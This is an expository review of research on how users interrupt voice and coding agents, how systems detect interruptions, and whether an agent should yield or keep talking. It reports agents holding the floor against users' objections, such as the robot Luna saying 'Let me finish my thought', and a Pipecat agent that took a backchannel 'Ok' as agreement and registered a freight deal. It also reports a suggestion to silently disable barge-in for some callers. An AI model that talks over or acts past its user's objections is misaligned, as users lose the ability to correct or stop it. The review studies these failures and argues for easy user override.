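Most of the conflicts ended within the time it takes to say one or two syllables, which is too short for anyone to give reasons. Yang and Heeman therefore looked for something simpler that could settle who went on speaking. They set aside five conflicts in which both speakers gave up, and checked how often each of several rules picked the winner:

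| Predicted winner | TRAINS | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| The louder speaker | 79% | 79% |
| The speaker with the higher pitch | 65% | 62% |
| The one who started first | 60% | 53% |
| The one who had not been speaking just before | 55% | 61% |

Yang and Heeman measured loudness by dividing each speaker's volume during the overlap by that speaker's average over the whole conversation, so a quiet person who spoke up would count as loud. On this measure, speakers who won the overlap in the card game averaged 1.12 and those who gave way averaged 0.98.

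This could simply mean that confident people speak loudly from the start and would have won anyway. The longer conflicts suggest that speakers also raise their voices to win. In conflicts lasting over 0.6 seconds, the two speakers were almost equally loud during the first half, at 1.03 for the eventual winner and 1.02 for the other. In the second half, the winner's loudness rose to 1.20, while the other's stayed at 1.02.

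Knowledge may also affect who wins. In TRAINS, the person playing the "system" won 16 of 23 conflicts. Yang and Heeman find this unsurprising because that person had the railway information and more practice at solving the problems, so both speakers would expect the "system" to have more to contribute. But if each side were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time.

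The "system" won 8 of the 15 conflicts in conversation segments that the user had opened, even though Strayer and Heeman found that people who open a segment usually keep the lead in it. It also won all 8 conflicts in segments that it had opened itself.

These habits save two cooperating people some time, but they would serve the user of a voice agent badly. The agent can be as loud as its designer likes and will nearly always have more information about flights than the user. A user who interrupts a flight-booking agent to say "no, the 15th" may know only one thing that isn't in the agent's data, but the agent needs that date to book the right flight.

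### Why users interrupt machines

Research on spoken dialogue systems divides the reasons for interruption a little differently. Khouzaimi, Laroche and Lefevre (2015), in *Turn-taking phenomena in incremental dialogue systems*, described three situations in which a system might interrupt its user: the user's message is unclear, it is incoherent, or it already contains enough for the system to go on. Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), in *SpokenUS*, turned this round to describe users who interrupt a system, and arrived at three reasons:

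- **Error recovery.** The user corrects the system. It begins "For two peo-" and the user says "No, it's three."
- **Clarification.** The user asks for a detail. The system says "It's nearby" and the user asks "Which address?"
- **Efficiency.** The user has heard enough and wants to move on. The system gets as far as "Successfully" and the user says "Thank you!"

Error recovery and clarification correspond roughly to Whittaker and Stenton's rules about false and ambiguous information. Those rules hardly cover efficiency, except where part of a plan is already done. Efficiency matters more with machines, because recorded prompts can be long and regular callers may already know them. A user who interrupts to save time isn't objecting to what the system is doing. For example, someone who says "thank you" over the end of a booking confirmation still wants the booking but doesn't need to hear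 the rest of the message.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish how much the user explains. The user can simply acknowledge what they have heard ("Aha"), object without giving a reason ("No, that's wrong"), or object and give the reason ("No, I said 4 people, not 2"). An objection without a reason is enough for an agent to hold off, but only the fuller version specifies what it should do instead.

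The three reasons come from a scheme for building test data, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how common each one is. They had a language model write interruptions into existing conversations, with each combination of reason and style equally likely. Three people then judged whether the interruption suited its context in 20 of the results, and 83% of their judgements were that it did. This shows that the interruptions are plausible, but not that real users interrupt for these reasons in these proportions.

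### How often callers barge in

Lee and colleagues write that barge-in occurs in up to 25% of responses in spoken dialogue systems, so they picked 25% of user turns as candidates for an interruption. They cite *Modeling user response timings in spoken dialog systems* (Witt, 2015) for the figure. An earlier paper, *Caller response timing patterns in spoken dialog systems* (Witt, 2012), used data from live commercial systems. If the 25% comes from similar data, it describes callers who answer a recorded prompt before it ends. The figure is also a maximum, so it does not show how often people interrupt voice agents in general.

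*Analyzing Temporal Transition of Real User's Behaviors in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno, 2007) examined 34 months of calls to a public telephone service in Kyoto that told callers when their bus would arrive. It counted a barge-in whenever the system had not played its prompt to the end. By this measure, 7,940 of 29,580 utterances (26.8%) were barge-ins.

Many of those barge-ins were not attempts to interrupt. The system misrecognised half of the barge-ins, compared with 17% of the utterances that followed a complete prompt. It had often stopped for background noise, the caller's breathing or a hesitation that it took to be the end of an utterance. If only the 3,937 correctly recognised barge-ins were deliberate, the rate would be 13%. Some of the others must have been deliberate too, so the true rate is probably between 13% and 27%.

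Komatani and colleagues found barge-in rates from 4% to 74% among 12 people who had each used the service more than 50 times. Three of them almost never interrupted at first, but their rates rose with use to between 49% and 74%. The others changed little, including one who interrupted often from the start. The callers whose rates rose had mostly met few recognition errors early on, while those who met many tended to listen to every prompt in full. People may therefore learn to interrupt a machine only once they trust it to understand them.

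Komatani and colleagues suggest using a caller's record of barging in to catch errors. Among callers who barged in less than a fifth of the time, the system correctly recognised only 19% of the barge-ins, so it could ignore or disallow barge-ins from these callers. This would prevent many false stops on a bus information phone line. But in an agent that spends money, it would remove the power to interrupt from users who had rarely needed it before, without their knowing.

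### How often users interrupt working agents

The largest body of data on interrupting agents that take actions comes from programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users who had completed around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn here is all the work that follows one message from the user, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

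Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking permission. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

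This is plausible, but other explanations could also fit the figures. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Experienced users may also have more to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, one message from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. "Expert" there meant someone who knew the subject of the task, not a long-time user of the product, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But if long-time users also set off longer chains of actions, their rate of interruption per action may not have risen.

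Among Anthropic staff, the trend went the other way. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. How often people interrupt therefore depends on both their experience and how well the agent works.

Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The most common reasons were these:

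| Reason for interrupting | Share | Nearest reason in the scheme for spoken systems |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Error recovery |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Efficiency |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | Efficiency |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | None |
| To change the requirements | 5% | None |

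The largest group fits Whittaker and Stenton's first rule, about false or missing information. No group in the table covers clarification, though the table leaves about a third of the interruptions unaccounted for. Users may interrupt a coding agent for clarification less often because its words stay on the screen, so a puzzled user can reread them or ask later. In the three groups in the middle of the table, which make up 31% of the interruptions, the user may have only wanted the agent to stop.

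*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in sessions collected from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed steady over the months of the study. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, the document that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

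Users objected after the agent had finished about ten times as often as they interrupted it. In 45.7% of turns, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model labelled the turns, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be explained by labelling errors. Waiting usually does a programmer little harm, since half of the turns lasted less than about 20 seconds and code is easy to change back. It would do more harm in the rare turns that ran for nearly an hour, or when the agent was doing something that nobody could undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

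Both sets of figures have gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only one company's product. Baumann and colleagues' figures come from early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the firm that makes the logging tool. They also leave out sessions in which the user gave up and kept none of the agent's work, which probably include some of the most emphatic interruptions.

The two studies disagree about how often the agent gives the user an opening by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and increasingly so as tasks grew harder. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. They call this surprising and do not explain it. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a question. Their example is a question asked through a special tool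 that has the user choose between options, but an agent can also just end its message with a question. If their figure is closer to the truth, coding agents resemble the pump instructors, who seldom gave the other person an opening.

Users were disproportionately likely to interrupt just after seeing a finished plan, before the agent had changed any code. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interruptions, the agent's last action was to leave Claude Code's planning mode and begin the work, although this step made up only about 0.1% of all agent actions. This pattern agrees with Whittaker and Stenton's rules about plans, since a user cannot notice an obstacle to a plan before knowing what the plan is.

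## How a system recognises that it is being interrupted

A text agent can easily detect an interruption because the user sends a new message. A voice agent has to detect it through a microphone, which also picks up coughs, televisions, other people and sometimes the agent's own voice.

### From sound to silence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE2*, describe VoiceBot, a research system that stops talking when the user barges in. Here is what would happen if someone said "no, the 15th" while it was speaking:

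1. **Detecting a sound.** VoiceBot runs a voice activity detector, a program that labels audio as speech or silence, on each 100 milliseconds of incoming sound.
2. **Deciding whether it is the user's speech.** Some systems compare the new voice with the user's. In VoiceBot, any change from silence to voice while the agent is talking counts as the user.
3. **Deciding whether it is a claim to the floor.** VoiceBot doesn't wait to find out. It signals an interruption before its speech recogniser has turned the sound into words, so "mm-hm" would stop it as surely as "no, the 15th".
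4. **Halting generation.** A coordinating program closes the connection to the component that produces speech.
5. **Discarding unplayed audio.** The coordinating program deletes any speech that the user's device has not yet collected, and opens a new connection for the next reply.

VoiceBot produces speech faster than it plays it. If its record of the conversation included everything it had produced, it might later refer to something the user never heard, such as a hotel. The user's device therefore requests audio one piece at a time, and VoiceBot adds the matching words to its record only after delivering that piece. The record is still slightly inexact because the system matches words to audio only roughly.

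VoiceBot stops talking regardless of what the user says, but it uses the meaning of their words to decide when to start again. After 100 milliseconds of silence, its language model estimates whether the user has finished, so someone who pauses after "no" may get time to add "the 15th". VoiceBot is slow to reply, taking an average of 2.7 seconds in five tests to start speaking after the user had finished.

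### Detection by sound and detection by meaning

Detecting interruptions by sound alone is fast and catches nearly all of them, but it also stops the agent when the user is only showing that they are listening. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, measured this on an agent that negotiates freight rates with truckers. They built three versions of the agent, using Pipecat, LiveKit and GPT-Live. Pipecat and LiveKit are frameworks that link a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. By default, a Pipecat agent stops talking after 0.2 seconds of user speech and a LiveKit agent after 0.5 seconds, whatever the words are. GPT-Live is an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. A program played the trucker in 15 calls to each version, using recordings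 of one of the researchers.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop | 0.34 s | 0.88 s | 1.24 s |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Treated the backchannel as an answer when it resumed | 10 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 19 |

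GPT-Live's results are hard to interpret because it often pauses for about a second in the middle of a reply. Some of the stops in its column were probably pauses that would have happened anyway.

The last row of the table matters most for an agent that can take actions. In one Pipecat call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen...", the trucker said "Ok", and the agent registered a deal at 16,500. The trucker had heard only the beginning of the message, but Pipecat's log contained all of it, including a final question about whether they agreed on the amount. In that log, "Ok" looked like a yes to the question. The same kind of error happened in 3 of the 15 Pipecat calls, 2 of the LiveKit calls and none of the GPT-Live calls. A record limited to delivered speech, like VoiceBot's, would probably have left out the question.

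Stopping did no harm in that call, but treating the sound as agreement to a contract did, because the sound was only enough evidence for a pause. An agent could stop on the sound alone and act on what the person said only once the words are clear.

Detecting interruptions by meaning also aims to avoid unnecessary stops. Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a detector from an audio encoder and a small language model. The detector reassesses everything the user has said so far with each new chunk of audio, and stops the agent only after classifying the speech as an interruption three times in a row.

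The researchers tested their system on SID-Bench, their own benchmark of 3,700 clips. Of these, 3,200 come from recorded conversations between people, half in Chinese and half in English. In each language, 500 clips contain only backchannels or fillers, 500 are interruptions from the first word, and 600 begin with a backchannel that turns into an interruption. The remaining 500 of the 3,700 clips contain noise or near-silence. Language models marked the word in the transcripts where each interruption began, and a speech-alignment program found the time of that word.

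SID-Bench combines both kinds of error in one score, Average Penalty Time:

APT = (1/N) × (sum of the penalties, in seconds, over all N clips)

Each response gets a penalty in seconds, and the agent's score is the average. For a correct stop, the penalty is the delay between the marked word and the stop. For a missed interruption, it is the length of the unwanted speech that follows. For a false stop, it is the whole planned length of the turn. Correctly carrying on has no penalty. Suppose an agent stops 0.4 seconds after one objection, talks for 3 seconds through another, stops for an "mm-hm" during an 8-second turn, and ignores a second "mm-hm". Its score is (0.4 + 3 + 8 + 0) / 4 = 2.85 seconds.

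| System | Basis for stopping | False interruptions | Average delay | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMN-VAD | Any speech | 84% | 0 s | 3.63 s |
| Freeze-Omni | Speech, with a better detector | 53% | 0.17 s | 2.13 s |
| FireRedChat | Speech in the user's voice | 48% | 1.05 s | 2.63 s |
| Moshi (no Chinese results) | The speech model's own output | 12% | 2.52 s | 3.19 s |
| Xia and colleagues' detector | Meaning | 12% | 0.39 s | 0.71 s |

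The detector based on meaning did best by a wide margin, but Xia and colleagues had trained it on conversations labelled in the same way as those in the test, which gave it an advantage.

SID-Bench also seems to judge detection by sound too harshly. It recorded false interruptions by FSMN-VAD in 91% of the English clips, but only 1,100 of those 1,600 clips (69%) contain a backchannel or filler that could have fooled the detector. SID-Bench must therefore have counted many stops as false when the user really was interrupting from the first word and would have been happy with the stop. Perhaps the detector fired a moment before the marked start of that word.

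Average Penalty Time is also a poor measure of override, because it counts only wasted seconds of conversation. In the example above, stopping for "mm-hm" wastes 8 seconds and missing an objection wastes 3. If the agent is buying a ticket, missing the objection is much worse.

### Where the decision sits

A system can make the decision to stop in a separate module, in a predictor that reads the language model's internal state, or in the speech model's own output. Lu and colleagues classify full-duplex systems this way. The location of the decision is partly independent of whether the system relies on sound or meaning, since a separate module can contain a language model.

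A separate module runs alongside the model that writes the replies. FireRedChat's module responded to barge-ins within about 0.17 seconds in its developers' tests, but took much longer on SID-Bench's recorded conversations, as the table shows. Lu and colleagues note that even when such a module decides within 0.1 seconds, the user waits about half a second for a reply, because the language model and synthesiser still have to produce one. This wait need not delay the moment when the system stops speaking. Designers can replace or test a separate module without retraining the main model.

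A module that uses meaning can decide faster if it waits for less of the sentence. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compares two decision rules on the interruptions in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, using the same predictions for both. When the system acted only after judging that a response was due, it succeeded in 89% of cases and took 3.38 seconds on average to decide. Letting it also act as soon as it recognised an interruption raised the success rate to 98% and cut the average time to 1.32 seconds. The user's intention is often clear well before the sentence ends, so a system can stop before it has heard all of "no, I need to fly on the 15th".

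MinMo, from Alibaba, uses a predictor instead. As its language model processes the conversation, it computes an internal state, a set of numbers that reflects what both parties have said so far. While the agent is speaking, a small network uses this state to classify the user's speech as a barge-in or a backchannel. The predictor can therefore use the language model's understanding without requiring a second large model, but if the language model's processing stalls, the predictor gets no new input. MinMo's developers estimated a delay of 0.6 seconds in theory and measured about 0.8 in practice. According to Lu and colleagues, the predictor's accuracy on backchannels was around 70 to 80%.

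In other systems, the decision to stop talking is part of what the speech model generates. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, produces a piece of output every 80 milliseconds while taking in the user's speech, and it stops talking by generating silence. Covo-Audio ends its turn by generating a special marker. According to OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, GPT-Live has no separate turn detector because its voice model can listen and speak at once.

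The speed of this arrangement varies. Moshi's developers reported a delay of about 0.2 seconds, but Moshi took 1.16 seconds to stop for interruptions in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* and over 2.5 seconds in SID-Bench. Systems that process sound in chunks also face a trade-off between responding quickly to interruptions and waiting through pauses. In *D2* (2026), a model using 80-millisecond chunks answered interruptions after 0.40 seconds but waited correctly through only 21% of the pauses in users' sentences. With chunks of just over a second, the same model took 1.30 seconds but waited through 62%.

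*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* uses two versions of a small speech model to examine how the user's speech should reach a model that makes the decision in its own output. CF-Duplex mixes the user's speech into the same stream as the model's own words, while XA-Duplex keeps it in a separate memory that the model can access.

| Interruptions in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* | Mixed (CF-Duplex) | Separate (XA-Duplex) |
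|---|---|---|
| Answered the interruption | 72% | 32% |
| Carried on regardless | 17% | 41% |
| Stop latency | 0.74 s | 1.18 s |

CF-Duplex, which mixes the streams, worked better overall than XA-Duplex. But when it missed an interruption, it often produced incoherent speech that blended the user's words with its own, while XA-Duplex usually finished what it had been saying. Users can notice and correct XA-Duplex's failure more easily. Blended speech would be especially worrying in an agent whose output can also trigger a purchase.

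Explicit training on interruptions also helped. CF-Duplex learned to generate a marker whenever the user interrupted. Without that marker, the share of interruptions it answered fell from 72% to 56%, and its stop latency rose from 0.74 to 1.90 seconds. The training examples also varied how long the model talked over the user. When they all used the shortest overlap, it answered only 58% of interruptions.

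### Four hard cases

For the four situations in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, the researchers synthesised 200 interruptions and 99 backchannels in the same voice as the user's first question. They made the 100 remarks to someone else quieter and slightly muffled, as though the user had turned away, and used a different, fainter voice for the 100 clips of background speech. A language model, GPT-4o, then reads a transcript of what the agent said next and assigns it to one of four categories:

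- **Respond:** the agent addresses the overlapping speech.
- **Resume:** it continues what it was saying.
- **Uncertain:** it expresses confusion, for instance by asking the user to repeat.
- **Unknown:** it says something irrelevant or nothing at all.

An agent should respond to interruptions and resume after the rest, though asking for clarification is acceptable when the speech is a side remark or comes from the background. These are the results for the five systems in the original test, all of them now old:

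| | Responded to interruptions | Resumed after backchannels | Resumed after remarks to others | Resumed after background speech | Stop latency for interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 0.23 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 1.42 s |
| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 1.16 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 2.20 s |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 2.25 s |

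The systems that were easiest to interrupt were also easily distracted. Nova Sonic was the hardest to distract, but it kept talking through 71% of genuine interruptions. GPT-4o Realtime fell silent after about 0.2 seconds in all four situations, which suggests that it stopped for almost any speech and only then selected a response. This worked well for backchannels (short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm"), after which it usually resumed what it was saying.

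A listener who says a backchannel such as "yeah" may only be showing attention, or may be about to add "but that's the wrong day". The word alone doesn't show which. A detector that relies on sound will stop the agent at once and sometimes be right by luck, while one that relies on meaning has to wait for the "but". SID-Bench includes 1,200 clips in which a backchannel grows into an interruption, whereas the backchannels in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* do not.

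Newer models do better on plain backchannels. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that its model handled 98% of them correctly and that no other system in the comparison exceeded 40%. But four of the five older systems in the table resumed after at least 70% of backchannels, so these results depend heavily on the test.

A user who says "no" is not always objecting. If the travel agent mentions that a storm has closed the user's favourite beach, the user may say "oh no" in sympathy, without wanting to change anything. Tone would help to distinguish this from an objection, but a system that passes only a transcript to its language model loses the tone. Neither SID-Bench nor *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* has a category for this case. Ignoring an objection is the worse mistake, because the agent may then buy the wrong ticket, whereas pausing for a sympathetic "no" causes only a brief delay.

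A system that recognises the "no" can also fail by mishearing the correction that follows. In the freight study, the trucker said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Where the agent's reply showed which figure it had understood, Pipecat and LiveKit had the wrong one in 11 of 12 cases, mostly because their speech recogniser had dropped the "five hundred". GPT-Live had the right figure in all 7 of its cases.

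**Speech to someone else.** In the benchmark, the wording often shows who the user is talking to, as in "Hey Grandma, I'm fine." But a user at home might turn to a partner and ask, "The 15th?", which could just as easily be a question for the agent. *Everything Counts* (2025) notes that designers usually build voice agents and robots for one user at a time, so conversations with several people create problems the designers did not anticipate.

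One way to keep background voices from interrupting the system is to have the detector respond only to the user's voice, as FireRedChat does. This works against a television, but it would also prevent a spouse from stopping a purchase on the user's behalf. Noise remains a problem too. In SID-Bench, FireRedChat ignored all 300 near-silent clips but stopped for 49 of the 200 noise clips, which included rain and typing.

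Moshi stopped during 168 of the near-silent clips, and Xia and colleagues conclude that it is sensitive to faint sounds such as breathing. It may also have paused or finished speaking without being interrupted, as GPT-Live often did in the freight study.

### What synthetic interruptions leave untested

Scores for handling interruptions depend on what a test counts as success. The earlier *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0* counts a success whenever the agent starts speaking after the interruption, and grades the content of the reply separately. On that test, *D2*'s model took the turn after 99.5% of interruptions at every chunk length, and Chen and colleagues' best model did so every time. XA-Duplex took the turn after 97% of interruptions in version 1.0 but addressed only 32% of those in version 1.5. The version 1.5 figure is more informative for override, because a user who says "no, the 15th" needs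 the agent to act on the new date.

Both versions rely on synthetic speech, which makes it easy to give every system identical input. But synthetic users speak clearly into a good microphone and follow a script. When the agent keeps talking, they do not raise their voices, start again, or give up. Lu and colleagues point out that nearly all benchmark audio is pre-recorded, so it cannot adapt to what the agent does.

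Recordings of real people partly solve this problem. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) lists HumDial, a competition that uses interruptions recorded by people, and SID-Bench draws on real conversations. But the speakers in SID-Bench were interrupting other people, and people may interrupt machines differently. *Everything Counts* describes studies in which older adults adjusted the timing of their speech to when a voice assistant was listening.

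Another gap is that most public test audio is in English. *IndicFDB* (2026) extends the interruption test to ten Indian languages. It uses 300 scenarios that language experts translated and checked, but the interruptions are still synthetic.

The tests also leave out interruptions that happen while the agent is silent. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), which compares 12 voice agents, counts an interruption as valid only if the agent is talking. VoiceBot likewise sends its interruption signal only while it is playing speech. If a user says "no" while such an agent is silently paying for a ticket, the agent would treat the word as the start of an ordinary turn and process it only after the user has finished speaking.

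### Whose interruptions are missed

Speech detectors work less well for some people than for others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that voice activity detectors mistake the pauses of people who stutter for silence. People with dementia may need to pause mid-sentence to plan what to say next, and turn-taking programs then cut them off. If such a user says "no" and pauses before "the 15th", the agent may start talking again before the user gives the date.

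Detectors can also miss speech. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) describes a test of two standard detectors on recordings of people with speech disorders. The detectors marked about 8,000 recordings as containing no speech. Some were empty, but others contained speech that the detectors had missed, and some medical conditions affected the detectors more than others did.

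A stop command may be particularly difficult for people who stutter. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on recognising their speech, lists five forms of stuttering: blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. In a silent block, the person tries to speak but makes no sound, so the agent has nothing to detect. Someone who repeats the first sound of "stop" in short bursts might not produce the half-second of speech that LiveKit requires by default.

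Accents probably cause more trouble for detection by meaning than for detection by sound, because a system has to understand the words to recognise an objection but not to detect a voice. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark whose simulated users have a range of accents, warns that voice agents that perform well only in ideal conditions may systematically give worse service to people with non-standard accents or speech impediments.

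None of these works measures how often agents fail to stop for such speakers, so the size of the gap is unknown. Usage logs could easily understate it, because people whom an agent often misunderstands may learn not to interrupt it, as some callers to the Kyoto bus line seem to have done.

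## Whether the system should stop talking or finish

When a system recognises an interruption, it can yield (stop talking) or hold (keep talking). Designers disagree about whether it should ever hold.

On one view, the user's speech always takes precedence. The agent works for the user, and it can easily repeat an unfinished sentence, while the user may have only a few seconds to prevent a wrong purchase. The agent also can't judge how important an interruption is until it has heard it. If it talks over "no, the 15th", it gives its own words priority without knowing what the user said. The rule is also easy to learn, because speaking always makes the agent stop.

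The other view is that a system should sometimes keep talking when the user interrupts. Yang and Heeman considered existing mixed-initiative systems limited because they released the turn whenever the user barged in. They argued that a system working with a person on a complex task might need to interrupt, or even fight for the turn. In their account, interrupting makes sense when staying silent would do more harm than the clash, and the same reasoning can justify refusing to give way. Suppose the travel agent says "The fare for the 15th is lower, but you can't..." and the user cuts in with "great, book it". A competent human travel agent would finish the sentence, because the user is about to buy a ticket without knowing its main drawback.

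An agent that always yields is also tiring for anyone who murmurs things like "mm-hm" while listening. In the freight calls that Popoca Moran and colleagues ran, the Pipecat agent typically fell silent for 2.1 seconds after stopping for such a backchannel, and the LiveKit agent for 3.3 seconds.

### What people do when someone interrupts them

The second view draws on human conversation, where speakers often do hold the floor. Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, analysed 246 interruptions in 15 popular YouTube videos of discussions, talk-show interviews and White House press briefings. They sorted the interruptions by what the interrupter was trying to do, and noted whether the speaker held the floor or yielded it:

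| The interrupter was... | Speaker held | Speaker yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 76 | 1 |
| Helping, for instance with a missing word | 17 | 6 |
| Asking for clarification | 14 | 4 |
| Disrupting: disagreeing, taking over or changing the subject | 63 | 65 |

With the first three kinds, speakers who held the floor still responded to the other person. They typically acknowledged an agreement and went on, paused while someone supplied a word, or answered a question before returning to their point. Most of these acknowledgements were nods and glances, which a voice agent on the telephone cannot give.

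Speakers yielded to about half of the disruptive interruptions, though the rate differed greatly by setting. They yielded to 41 of 60 in the discussions, which included heated debates, but to only 17 of 54 on the talk shows. Speakers who kept talking ignored the interruption, repeated the few words it had overlapped, or said that they wanted to finish. They said this to the more aggressive interrupters, who broke in early in the turn or kept trying.

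This is weak evidence about what an AI agent should do. The people in the videos were performing for an audience, and part of a press secretary's job is to control what gets discussed. None of them was carrying out a task for the person who interrupted, as a travel agent does for a client.

### A robot that chose between yielding and holding

Cao and colleagues built these patterns into Luna, a social robot that converses using a language model. When someone spoke over it, Luna followed these rules:

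| What Luna detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Its own name, or "stop" | Yielded at once |
| Less than two seconds of its speech left | Finished |
| Agreement of one or two words | Continued |
| Longer agreement, or help | Said something like "yes", nodded and continued |
| A request for clarification | Answered, then continued |
| Disruption in the first five seconds of its turn | Said that it wanted to finish, summarised the rest, then yielded |
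| Disruption later in its turn | Yielded at once |

The first two rules were fixed. For the others, the language model GPT-4o-mini classified the user's intent from the conversation so far and the time since Luna started talking.

The five-second rule copies the way people defend a turn they have only just begun. It would suit a travel-booking agent badly. If the agent starts with "I'm booking the 14th", a user who wants another date will object within a second or two, when an objection saves the most trouble.

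The researchers tried Luna on 21 people aged 18 to 30. In one task, each participant had five minutes to choose seven of 15 items for surviving in a desert, while Luna tried to persuade them. In the other, they prepared a short talk on capital punishment, and Luna argued against whichever side they took. To provoke interruptions, the researchers also had Luna talk for about a minute twice in each task, first to introduce itself with disclaimers and later to tell an unrelated story or facts.

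Participants interrupted 121 times in about 207 minutes, and 92 of the interruptions were disruptive. Cao and colleagues excluded ten, half of them because of a network fault. They judged that Luna handled 104 of the other 111 successfully, or 93.69%. Success depended heavily on which rule applied:

| What decided Luna's response | Interruptions | Handled successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Luna heard its name or "stop" | 43 | 43 |
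| Luna had less than two seconds left | 13 | 13 |
| The language model classified the intent | 55 | 48 |

The classifier classified the intent correctly in 44 of its 55 cases (80%). Some of its errors did no harm, as when it labeled a disruptive question a request for clarification and Luna answered the question anyway.

Success here meant that Luna addressed the interruption without a breakdown in the conversation, which is a lower standard than an override requires. All five occasions on which Luna insisted on wrapping up counted as successes. In one exchange, Luna had just told a participant that they seemed stressed when the participant interrupted to propose taking a pistol for signaling. Luna replied "Let me finish my thought" and kept talking about the benefits of a break.

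Disruptive interruptions matter most for override. The classifier misclassified four of the 30 that reached it as agreement or help, and Luna kept talking. All four users tried again and succeeded. Having to repeat an interruption is a minor annoyance in a conversation about desert survival, but a second attempt might come too late to stop a purchase.

Cao and colleagues let people bypass the classifier by saying "stop" or the robot's name, "Luna", because people often want more control and predictability from a machine than from another person. The bypass worked whenever the speech recogniser caught the word, since the system didn't have to infer intent, but the recogniser missed it in 4 of 47 cases. In two of these, the classifier then labelled the interruption as agreement. Some participants liked having a designated way to stop the robot, while others felt rude saying "stop" or calling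 its name, so an agent also has to yield when people object in other words.

Participants felt less included in the discussion when Luna mishandled more of their interruptions (a correlation of −0.43), and they were less satisfied with it (−0.35). Feeling included meant feeling heard, respected and valued. With only seven failures in the whole study, a few unhappy participants could account for much of these correlations. People who were getting on badly with Luna may also have interrupted it in ways that were harder to handle.

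Of the 18 participants who remembered interrupting Luna, three found it hard because they wanted Luna to yield immediately every time. One participant who saw Luna as a tool said that "my speech should take precedence over anything it says". Cao and colleagues conclude that a robot's behaviour should fit its role, so an authoritative robot in a critical task should yield less readily than an assistant. They advise caution, because people tend to comply with authoritative robots even when the robots are wrong. That seems a good reason to let people interrupt such robots easily too.

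### How people judge an agent that holds the floor

Cumbal, Kantharaju and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Finish First*, compared yielding and holding more directly. Forty people played a game in pairs, in which they had about five minutes to get five pieces of information out of a talkative alien on a screen. Each pair met three aliens, which responded to interruptions differently:

- One ignored them and kept talking.
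- One yielded, answered, and then returned to its subject.
- One paused to let the player speak, said something like "Hold on, let me finish first", finished, and only then answered.

A hidden human operator interpreted what the players said, so that failures of language understanding would not affect the comparison. The first four rows below show the players' average ratings:

| | Ignored | Yielded | Finished first |
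|---|---|---|---|
| Likability (out of 5) | 3.83 | 3.76 | 3.11 |
| Attentiveness | 3.42 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Difficulty of getting a word in | 3.35 | 2.78 | 3.58 |
| Satisfaction with the information collected | 3.50 | 3.32 | 2.82 |
| Pieces of information collected (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.85 | 4.15 |

Players disliked the alien that asked to finish, and rated it less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the others. Surprisingly, they liked the alien that ignored interruptions as much as the one that yielded. Cumbal and colleagues suggest that players attributed being ignored to technical limits, but took "let me finish first" to mean that the alien considered its own words more important. The wording may have been harsher than intended, and the game set the players against the alien, so people might judge a cooperative agent more kindly.

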